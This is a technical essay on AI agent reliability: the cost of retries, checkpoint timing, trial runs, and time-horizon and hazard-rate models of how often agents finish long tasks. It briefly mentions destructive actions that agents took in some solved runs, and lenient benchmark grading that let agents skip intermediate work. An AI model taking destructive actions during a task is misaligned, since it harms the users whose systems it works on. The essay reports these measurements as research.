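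Parallel runs can't learn from one another. Suppose a first attempt succeeds 20% of the time because the agent doesn't know about a change in a software library, and later attempts succeed 60% of the time because the agent has read the error message. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is then 95% if they run in sequence and 59% if they run in parallel. In the AIDE experiments, a shared record of bugs cut the average number of attempts needed to escape a bug streak from 6.43 to 1.40, which indicates how much this kind of learning can help.

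Running attempts in rounds is a compromise between running them one at a time and running them all at once. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that improves existing prediction models this way. It typically runs four experiments at once, each testing a change to the current best model. When all four have finished, the system keeps the best one if it is an improvement, and the agent uses the results to propose the next four. A slow experiment delays the next round, but every experiment in a round has the same baseline. The system improved 28 of 100 models on held-out data.

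### Later attempts cost more per success

In practice, retries raise the average compute and time per success, because the easy tasks succeed first and the hard ones remain. If every task were equally hard, and each attempt used an amount a of compute or time and succeeded with probability p, the average would be a/p whether the agent could try once or ten times.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, gives an example in which the agent has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and 10% on the other half. On the first attempt it solves half of all tasks, so each success costs 2a. Of the tasks that remain, 90% are hard. A second attempt at those costs 0.5a per original task and solves another 9%, so each added success costs about 5.6a. For two attempts, the average cost per success rises by a factor of

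1 + V / pass@2,

where V is again the variance of success rates across tasks. Here V is 0.16 and pass@2 is 0.59, so the average rises by 27%.

Huang then applied the idea to records of the coding agent OpenHands, which had used GPT-5 to attempt each of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems four times. He replayed the attempts in every possible order and stopped each sequence at the first success.

| Attempts allowed | Problems solved | Average cost per problem solved | Cost of each additional problem solved |
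|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

The fourth attempt costs $10.14 per added solution, over 14 times as much as the first. It may still be worth paying for if a solved problem is worth more than that, and an engineer's time for the same repair probably costs more. This choice is hard to see from the average of $1.32, which spreads the cost over the problems that were cheap to solve.

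With four attempts, the same calculation gave a typical rise in cost per success of 77% for 12 other coding set-ups and 24% for agents that serve simulated customers. All these figures assume that the agent uses the benchmark's tests to decide when to stop. They also cover only retries that start fresh, without notes from earlier attempts, so an agent that learns from its failures might have a lower cost per success.

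### How often to save a training run

A checkpoint limits how much training a crash destroys, but each save takes time. Let C be the time to save, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes a share C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval on average, which takes a share T/(2M). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, at

T = √(2CM).

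This is Young's formula from 1974. If saving takes 2 minutes and failures come every 10 hours on average, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 600), or about 49 minutes. Saving and lost work together then take about 8% of the time. An interval of 25 or 98 minutes raises this only to about 10%, so a rough estimate of the average time between failures is good enough. At 10 minutes or 4 hours, the total is about 21%.

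Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents interruptions on a cluster training a 102-billion-parameter language model. In 1,294 hours of training on 60 machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56 hours. Some of these were deliberate stops by operators. Each interruption lost an average of 0.98 hours of training, and reloading the data and checkpoint took another 33 minutes.

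Saving took only about 18 seconds, so the formula gave an interval of 45 minutes for the main phase of training. The operators used 133.5 minutes. By the formula, they lost 2.2% of the time instead of 1.3%, which is a small increase, and they saved far fewer files.

Automatic restarts worked less well than the checkpoints. Lablup's software restarted failed jobs 73 times in 12 series, only four of which ended in a working run. Manual restarts succeeded 12.5% of the time. Restarting a job can't fix a broken machine, so these failures behave like the errors that recur on every attempt.

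At a larger scale, restarting can take longer than redoing the lost work. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that training at Meta was productive 95% to 97% of the time on about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, which leaves 8 productive minutes in 18, or 44%. Saving progress more often can't shorten the recovery. *SPARe* (2026) explains that Young's formula for how often to save minimises training time when lost progress is the main source of waste, but a different rule applies when restarts are the main source. Salpekar and colleagues restart only the affected part of the system while the rest continues, which raises productive time to 80%.

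Silent errors also slowed the Meta training runs, where invalid numbers or silently corrupted data caused 37 interruptions. The interruptions came from only seven machines, but finding each cause took several hours to several days.

Hardware failures will rarely interrupt an agent's small experiment on one machine, but the agent may lose the machine for other reasons. At LinkedIn, for example, other jobs can take over the GPUs that agents are using. M is then the mean time between such interruptions.

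Young's formula assumes that failures are detected immediately. If the agent discovers an error only when it checks the work at the next checkpoint, it loses the whole interval instead of half. The best interval is then about √(CM), where C includes the time for the check. With C = 2 minutes and M = 10 hours, that is about 35 minutes.

### Small trial runs

A trial run on a little data can detect a failure before the agent starts the full run. Suppose a six-hour run fails 40% of the time, and a ten-minute trial would reveal half of those failures. Without the trial, the agent needs an average of 10 hours of computing per success. With it, the agent spends ten minutes on every attempt but starts the six-hour run in only 80% of them, so the average falls to 8.3 hours.

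*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that ran more than 500 rounds of experiments in four deep learning projects. Before launching each experiment, the agent must run a short trial of the code, typically two training steps. These trials stopped 18% of the planned experiments, often because array shapes didn't match or an import was missing. Under 3% of the experiments that went ahead crashed later, so the trials caught at least 88% of the crashes.

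These figures come only from Zhang, who built the system and did not run it without trials for comparison. The trials also save less than 18% of the computing time, because an error that appears within two training steps would have stopped the full run almost as quickly, and the system, which checks every 15 minutes whether training is still going, would soon have noticed. A trial saves the most when it also covers the end of the script, because a crash while saving the model wastes the entire run.

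A trial can also look for errors that don't cause a crash. The LinkedIn system trains each new model for 30 steps on a single GPU and checks that the loss, a measure of the model's errors, goes down. It also checks whether the predictions are nearly all the same, which would expose the array mistake that makes the hospital model predict one average risk for every patient, and whether the loss starts unusually low, which might point to leaked data. Ray and colleagues don't report how many errors the trial caught.

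### Budgets and costs in practice

The table shows the time limits in several studies of research agents and how many times an agent could repeat a one-hour or six-hour experiment within them. The counts assume the agent runs one experiment at a time, and they are upper limits because they leave out the time it spends thinking and writing code.

| Source | Time limit | Full retries of a one-hour experiment | Full retries of a six-hour experiment |
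|---|---|---|---|
| Au and colleagues, prediction tasks | 2 hours | 1 | 0, and no first run |
| RE-Bench, research engineering, as cited by Wang and colleagues | up to 8 hours | 7 | 0 |
| Bespoke Labs, *AutoResearchExam* | 24 hours | 23 | 3 |
| Ray and colleagues, model improvement | 48–72 hours | 47–71 | 7–11 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, open-ended research | 6 days | 143 | 23 |

Benchmarks with short time limits mostly test whether an agent can recover from errors in quick experiments. An agent whose experiment needs a six-hour training run may not have time to retry within such a limit, so success rates on these benchmarks may overstate how well agents handle larger experiments.

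An agent can run out of money for retries before it runs out of time. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have afforded another attempt, although more than half of its time remained. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents had enough money left for one complete retry.

In Zhang's system, by contrast, language model calls cost only $0.08 to $0.16 per day, because the agent makes none while a model trains. Each project completed two to four experiments a day, so the agent could repeat a failed experiment one to three times in that period. Training hardware limits such a system much more than the price of the language model does.

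Failed attempts can account for most of the time spent per usable result, even when each attempt is short. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had five agents write tasks for training language models. Each attempt took between 41 and 48 minutes on average, but a usable result took between 202 and 410 minutes. The twofold difference between agents came almost entirely from how many of their results were usable.

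A repair can take much less time than a new start. LinkedIn's system for converting models to another software framework took a median of 2.5 hours to set up a project and produce a first version that it could score, while each later round of repair took a median of 46 minutes. The median run needed four rounds in total, and one in ten needed ten or more, so even short repairs add up.

### Whether cost grows exponentially with task length

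People often argue that agents will become uneconomical on long tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. If the success rate halves with every further horizon, an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of ten-hour tasks and 0.4% of forty-hour tasks. It needs 2^(t/5) attempts on average to complete a task of t hours, while the cost of a person doing the task grows only in proportion to t.

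Suppose the agent costs $15 for each hour of human work it attempts, and a person costs $150 an hour. For a five-hour task, the agent costs $150 per success and the person $750. For a forty-hour task, the agent needs 256 attempts and costs about $154,000, against $6,000 for the person. The costs are equal at about 17 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper or doubling its horizon moves this point to about 33 hours.

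The arithmetic is right if the agent discards the whole attempt after every failure. In the next table, the agent instead retries any step whose error it notices, and repeats the whole task only if a perfect final check finds an error it missed. As before, p is 0.95 and c is the share of errors the agent notices immediately.

| Detection coverage (c) | Steps per success, 20-step task | Steps per success, 200-step task |
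|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 5.7 million |
| 0.5 | 34 | 37,000 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 1,700 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 355 |
| 1 | 21 | 211 |

When coverage c is below 1, compute and time still grow exponentially with task length, but more slowly. At c = 0.8, the exponent grows about a fifth as fast as at c = 0. Compute and time grow in proportion to length only if the agent finds every error within a fixed number of steps, as in the policy of checking every four steps.

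Imperfect checks can come close to this if they are independent. Suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of right ones. With one check per step, a 200-step task succeeds 10% of the time. If the agent accepts a step only after three independent checks approve it, the success rate rises to 89%. At the price of GPT-6 Astra's checks, a run then costs as much as about 1,050 steps instead of 430. But three checks by the same model may all miss the same mistake, and then the extra checks improve the success rate very little.

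The Towers of Hanoi experiment is the clearest counterexample to the exponential argument. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the system spent nearly all of its model calls on the first three rounds of voting, so each of the million moves took only a few calls on average. A system that restarted the task after every mistake would never have finished. But few research tasks can be split into steps that can be settled by a vote.

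Some evidence suggests that real agents cost more per hour of work as tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord analysed a chart from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, showing how each model's time horizon grows as spending per task rises. Ord divided the cost by the horizon to get an hourly rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, the same as the cheapest rate for a human engineer on the chart. A task 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much.

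Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates, even at the point where each was cheapest. Ord calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, some of the prices were estimates, and all the models are now over a year old. The costs come from letting a model use more compute on its tasks, so we can't tell from them whether restarts, repairs or longer deliberation made the longer tasks so expensive.

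## How well recovery rates predict end-to-end success

The formulas in the earlier sections predict an agent's chance of finishing a whole task from its error and repair rates. Testing such a prediction requires the same agent's results on both the parts of a task and the whole task.

### Twenty tasks in a row

*APIFlow-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark from the software company Postman, provides both. Its tasks involve APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to online services. Each task starts with a request that has just failed, for example because an access token has expired, and the error message accurately hints at the cause. The agent has to get the request working, finish a job and return an answer. The benchmark has 241 single tasks and 226 chains, which combine up to 20 of these tasks in one simulated service. Nineteen models attempted each task and chain five times.

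GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single tasks, so the formula pⁿ predicts that it would complete 0.949²⁰, or 35%, of 20-task chains. It completed 72.7%. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 45.5% to 90.9%, because only eleven simulated services have full-length chains, but the predicted 35% is still below it.

The gap was similar across all 19 models, with 41.4% predicted and 74.4% observed, excluding two services whose 20-task chains no model ever completed. The prediction used each model's own success rate in each service, so differences between models or services can't have produced the gap. For two-task chains, the prediction matched the result almost exactly, although large errors in individual services cancelled out.

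The researchers suggest two causes. One is lenient grading. A chain counts as solved if the final task and the earlier results that the grader considers essential are correct, so an agent can skip much of the work in between. The median successful run on a 20-task chain made only 14 tool calls. GPT-5.5's 72.7% is about what pⁿ would give for a chain of six tasks (0.949⁶ ≈ 73%).

The other cause is real competence. A model that understands a service well enough to handle its early tasks tends to handle the later ones too, so failures are concentrated in a few chains instead of spread evenly. The researchers did not measure how much each cause contributes, but grading every intermediate task would show this.

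Neither cause has much to do with repair. The 94.9% already accounts for errors that GPT-5.5 made and corrected within a task. Multiplying the success rates for the parts can therefore give half the true success rate for the whole, even when those rates account for repair.

In 169 of the 219 failed runs on the nine remaining services, the agent put the service into the correct state and failed only because it returned a wrong answer, for example one with a missing field. All but two of these runs came from two services. On the other seven, the published counts imply that the models completed about 92% of the 20-task chains, close to the 92.9% for single tasks. Chain length mattered much less than whether the chain ended in an answer that agents tended to get wrong. Errors in the final answer are also the hardest to recover from, because no later step can reveal them.

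### Predicting success from first mistakes

The runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled can be used to test a formula that includes recovery. The formula assumes that runs without a mistake always succeed and that runs with one succeed at the measured recovery rate. In software repair, the average run has 28 steps and an agent errs on 3.0% of the steps that follow a correct one, so its chance of making no mistake is 0.97²⁸, or 43%. Agents solved 72% of the software tasks in which they made a mistake, so the predicted success rate is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.72, or 84%. Terminal tasks have 33 steps and a 5.3% error rate, and agents solved 19% of those in which they made a mistake. The same calculation for these tasks gives a success rate of 17% without recovery and 32% with it.

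Rahman and colleagues' published counts and percentages imply that agents solved about 75% of the software tasks and 36% of the terminal tasks. The table shows that the apparent agreement between these figures and the predictions is mostly luck.

| | Software, predicted | Software, actual | Terminal, predicted | Terminal, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a mistake | 43% | 54% | 17% | 55% |
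| Solved, if the run has no mistake | 100% | about 76% | 100% | about 51% |
| Solved, if the run has a mistake | 72% (measured) | 72% | 19% (measured) | 19% |
| Solved, all runs | 84% | about 75% | 32% | about 36% |

The formula makes two errors that partly cancel. It predicts far too few terminal runs without a mistake because mistakes cluster in some runs, a pattern the two-state chain also did not capture. It also treats every run without a mistake as a success, but agents failed about half of those runs on terminal tasks. Correcting only the share of runs without a mistake makes the prediction worse, raising it to 87% for software tasks and 64% for terminal tasks.

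A run can fail without a marked mistake for several reasons. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive error in about 43% of the failed runs, and they describe these as failures that build up gradually. The annotators may also have missed some silent errors. They also would not mark a mistake when an agent's choice was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong.

The recovery rates also need to be compared with the success rates of runs without mistakes. In software repair, agents solved 72% of the tasks with a mistake and about 76% of those without one, so making a mistake barely changed their chances. Some of those mistakes probably never threatened the result. In the terminal, agents solved 19% of the tasks with a mistake and about 51% of those without one. A terminal run with a mistake may fail because the agent never repaired it, or because the agent repaired it and then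 failed for the same unknown reasons as half of the runs without mistakes. We can't tell from the 19% how often each happened.

The calculation is also partly circular, because the measured recovery rate comes from the final results of the flawed runs, which are nearly half of the runs the formula is supposed to predict. A real forecast would have to apply the rate to new tasks.

It is also unclear which number of steps to use. A few very long runs raise the average above the typical length. In the part of the data that became the benchmark, the median terminal run with a mistake had 24 steps, and using 24 instead of the average of 33 raises the predicted share of runs without a mistake from 17% to 27%. Even a long run may contain few steps that matter. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that took 98 actions when renaming its own account, only two of which changed anything outside its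 control.

### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

Time horizons offer a way to study long tasks without counting steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, recorded how often agents succeed on tasks that take people different amounts of time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of the results: an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of work that a person would need for the task. In this model, the success rate halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

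This is pⁿ with n counted in minutes instead of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that current agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. In METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would put it near 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human curve mixed people of different abilities, which could produce the same slower decline.

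In early 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed the METR data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ).

When k = 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model tested, mostly around 0.6. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but the consistency of the result convinced Ord, who withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives k for humans as about 0.37.

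| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate therefore gives higher success rates than a constant one on tasks longer than the horizon, and lower success rates on shorter tasks. A constant rate puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, and k = 0.6 puts it at between a sixth and a seventh. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports roughly a fifth, which lies between the two models and corresponds to a k of about 0.7.

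The choice of curve matters most when an agent has to succeed nearly every time. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has a 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time, of about nine minutes under a constant hazard rate and about 31 seconds under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it makes the 99% horizon about 20 times as long as under the Weibull. He slightly favours the Weibull curve but concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence.

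### Why the shape of the curve doesn't reveal recovery

Neither the falling hazard rate nor the constant rate shows whether agents recover from mistakes, though Ord first read the constant rate as evidence that they don't.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate even without repair, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in half of its tasks and on 10% of steps in the other half, and every error is final. Its average success rate is 63% on tasks of 10 steps, 47% on tasks of 20 and 34% on tasks of 40. If the hazard rate were constant, a success rate of 47% at 20 steps would fall to 22% at 40. The average hazard rate falls from 5.5% at the first step to 1.2% after 40 steps, because by then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks. Between 10 and 40 steps, this mixture matches a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the value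 Hamilton found for agents.

Results from *APIFlow-Bench* suggest that such mixtures are common. The share of tasks that the strongest models solved in all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the share they solved in an average attempt. If a model had the same 88% chance on every task, it would solve only about 53% of them five times in a row. The small gap indicates that these models solve most tasks either every time or never.

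An agent that repairs most of its errors can have a constant hazard rate. In the three-state model, the hazard rate settles at a constant level, and better recovery lowers that level. An agent with a half-life of ten hours could rarely make errors and never recover from them, or it could make errors often and repair almost all of them.

Hamilton's estimates give another reason to doubt that k measures recovery. The value of k barely changed as models improved, while the hazard rate fell at every task length. If k measured recovery, agents would have barely improved at it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a much larger share of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on the same desktop tasks.

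The METR data also come from separate tasks of different lengths, so they don't measure how the risk changed within a single run. To test for recovery, a researcher could run the same agent repeatedly on one task and record when each attempt goes wrong and whether the agent recovers.

### Do correlated errors make long tasks harder?

Khanal and colleagues make the opposite claim to the one *APIFlow-Bench* supports. They argue that success falls faster than pⁿ as tasks get longer, because an agent that has made one error tends to make more. In an appendix, they give an upper limit on the chance that all T steps succeed:

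P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2),

where ε is the error rate per step and ρ measures how strongly errors go together. With ρ above zero, the limit drops below the chance for independent errors.

A two-step task shows that the limit is wrong. Suppose each step fails 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both steps fail 1% of the time and both succeed 81% of the time. Now suppose the errors are slightly correlated, so that both steps fail 2% of the time. Each step still fails 10% of the time, so exactly one fails in 16% of runs and neither fails in 82%. This case is ρ = 1 in the paper's notation, for which the formula's upper limit is 81.1%, below the actual success rate of 82%.

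Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. But if the average number stays the same, having more runs with many errors also means having more runs with none. In the extreme case, an agent errs on 5% of steps and all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs. It then completes 95% of 20-step tasks without an error, compared with 36% if the errors are independent. Error-free runs also become more common whenever a shared cause, such as a hard task or a false belief, raises the error rate on every step of some runs while the overall average stays the same.

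The researchers' data don't show failure steadily accelerating with task length either. They treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long. They cite Qwen3 30B, which solved 75.8% of short tasks. A constant failure rate would predict 33% on long tasks, but it solved 22.2%. Across all ten models, six did worse than this rule predicts on medium tasks, but eight did better on long ones. Average success hardly changed between long tasks (50.5%) and very long ones (52.1%), which take a person at least two hours.

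The sharp early drop may mean that the longer tasks are harder at every step. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Khanal and colleagues see this as a sign of correlated errors, but a harder first subtask would have the same effect. The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

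Correlated errors can still harm an agent that relies on repair. If each error makes the next more likely, a run that has gone wrong has more errors to fix, and the agent has to fix them while already confused.

### Could an agent have no time limit?

An agent that repairs errors faster than it makes them might seem able to work indefinitely. The METR paper reaches a similar conclusion by definition. In a passage that the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* quotes, METR says that artificial general intelligence will have an "infinite" horizon. If a system can complete every task that expert humans can at some success rate, no task is long enough to bring it below that rate. This doesn't explain how a system would reach that point.

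The argument that repair helps agents finish long tasks draws on the older idea of error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* notes that engineers can treat digital computers as error-free, even though individual bits flip all the time, because the machines keep correcting them.

In the three-state model, if no error is ever fatal during the run, the chance that the work is clean settles at r/(q + r), where q is the chance of introducing an error at each step and r is the chance of removing one. This chance is above 50% exactly when r is larger than q, so an agent that repairs errors faster than it makes them has no finite 50% horizon in this model. To stay above 80% forever, the agent must repair errors four times as fast as it makes them, and to stay above 99%, 99 times as fast.

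The post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* argues that an agent's horizon can't be infinite as long as unrecoverable errors have any chance of occurring. If an agent makes errors on a share q of steps, and a share u of those errors is irreversible, its 50% horizon is at most about 0.69/(qu) steps. With an error on 3% of steps, that is about 230 steps if one error in ten is irreversible and 2,300 if one in a hundred is. If each destructive action that Rahman and colleagues found in solved runs counted as a failure, the horizon would be very roughly 1,800 to 8,000 steps, however well the agent repaired its other errors.

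An average repair rate hides errors that the agent never detects. Suppose an agent makes errors on 3% of steps (q = 0.03), repairs 90% of them at a rate of 0.25 per step, and never notices the other 10%. The chance that its work is free of errors falls below 50% after about 200 steps, because the unnoticed errors accumulate. But its average repair rate is r = 0.225, over seven times its error rate, so the formula r/(q + r) gives an 88% chance of error-free work on tasks of any length. On long tasks, the agent has to repair each kind of error faster than it makes that kind.

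Checking can greatly increase the number of steps an agent can complete, but a limit remains. In the Towers of Hanoi system, if each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes gives a 50% chance of completing nearly 70 million steps without an error. This estimate covers only errors that voting can catch.

### What a sound prediction needs

A recovery rate measured on one set of tasks predicts success on another only if the mix of errors is similar. Suppose an agent makes errors of several types. For type i, let εᵢ be the error rate per step, cᵢ the share it notices in time, aᵢ the share of noticed errors it repairs, and hᵢ the chance that an unrepaired error spoils the result. If errors are rare and independent, then over n steps

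P(success) ≈ exp(−n × Σ εᵢhᵢ(1 − cᵢaᵢ)),

where Σ means adding up the types.

For example, suppose an agent notices 91% of loud errors and 59% of silent ones, the rates that Kraishan measured for tool faults. Assume that it repairs 90% of the loud errors it notices and 30% of the silent ones it notices, and that any unrepaired error makes the task fail. On a coding benchmark, it errs on 5% of steps and 80% of its errors are loud, so it repairs 69% of its errors and completes 46% of 50-step tasks. In the hospital task, it also errs on 5% of steps, but only 50% of its errors are loud, so it repairs about 50% of its errors and succeeds 28% of the time over 50 steps. Using the benchmark's 69% recovery rate to predict success in the hospital task would give 46%.

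The number of errors in a run also affects its chance of success. *ReflectPO* therefore measures the share of wrong steps that an agent later corrects and the share of runs with errors in which it corrects all of them. Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another, so it could rarely succeed on the second unless it repaired its errors or they were harmless.

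Watching ordinary runs isn't enough to measure these rates, because the difficulty of a task affects both the repairs and the final result. A researcher can avoid this by intervening:

1. Save the state of the files and the context at random points in runs that are going well.
2. Make copies of each state, and put an error of a known type into half of them.
3. Let the agent continue from every copy several times, without a warning.
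4. Record for each type of error how often the agent notices it, how often it removes it, and how often it completes the task.

Observed recovery rates lack a baseline, which the copies without an error provide. If the agent finishes 60% of the tasks from the copies without an error and 45% from the copies with one, the error lowers the completion rate by 15 percentage points, whatever else tends to go wrong in those tasks. Inserting the same error at different distances from the end would show whether it becomes harder to repair the longer it goes uncorrected.

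Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, so a researcher could start from real mistakes, as Hu and colleagues and Dokme and colleagues did. Running the agent from each state and from a matching copy without the mistake would show how much of the low success rate comes from the mistake and how much from the difficulty of the task. A mistake is hard to remove cleanly after the agent has spent thirty steps building on it, so this comparison works best for errors caught early.

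Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks. The comparison in *APIFlow-Bench* shows how researchers can test a proposed theory. They can measure the rates on short tasks, publish a forecast for long tasks made of the same parts, and grade every part of the long tasks as strictly as the short ones.
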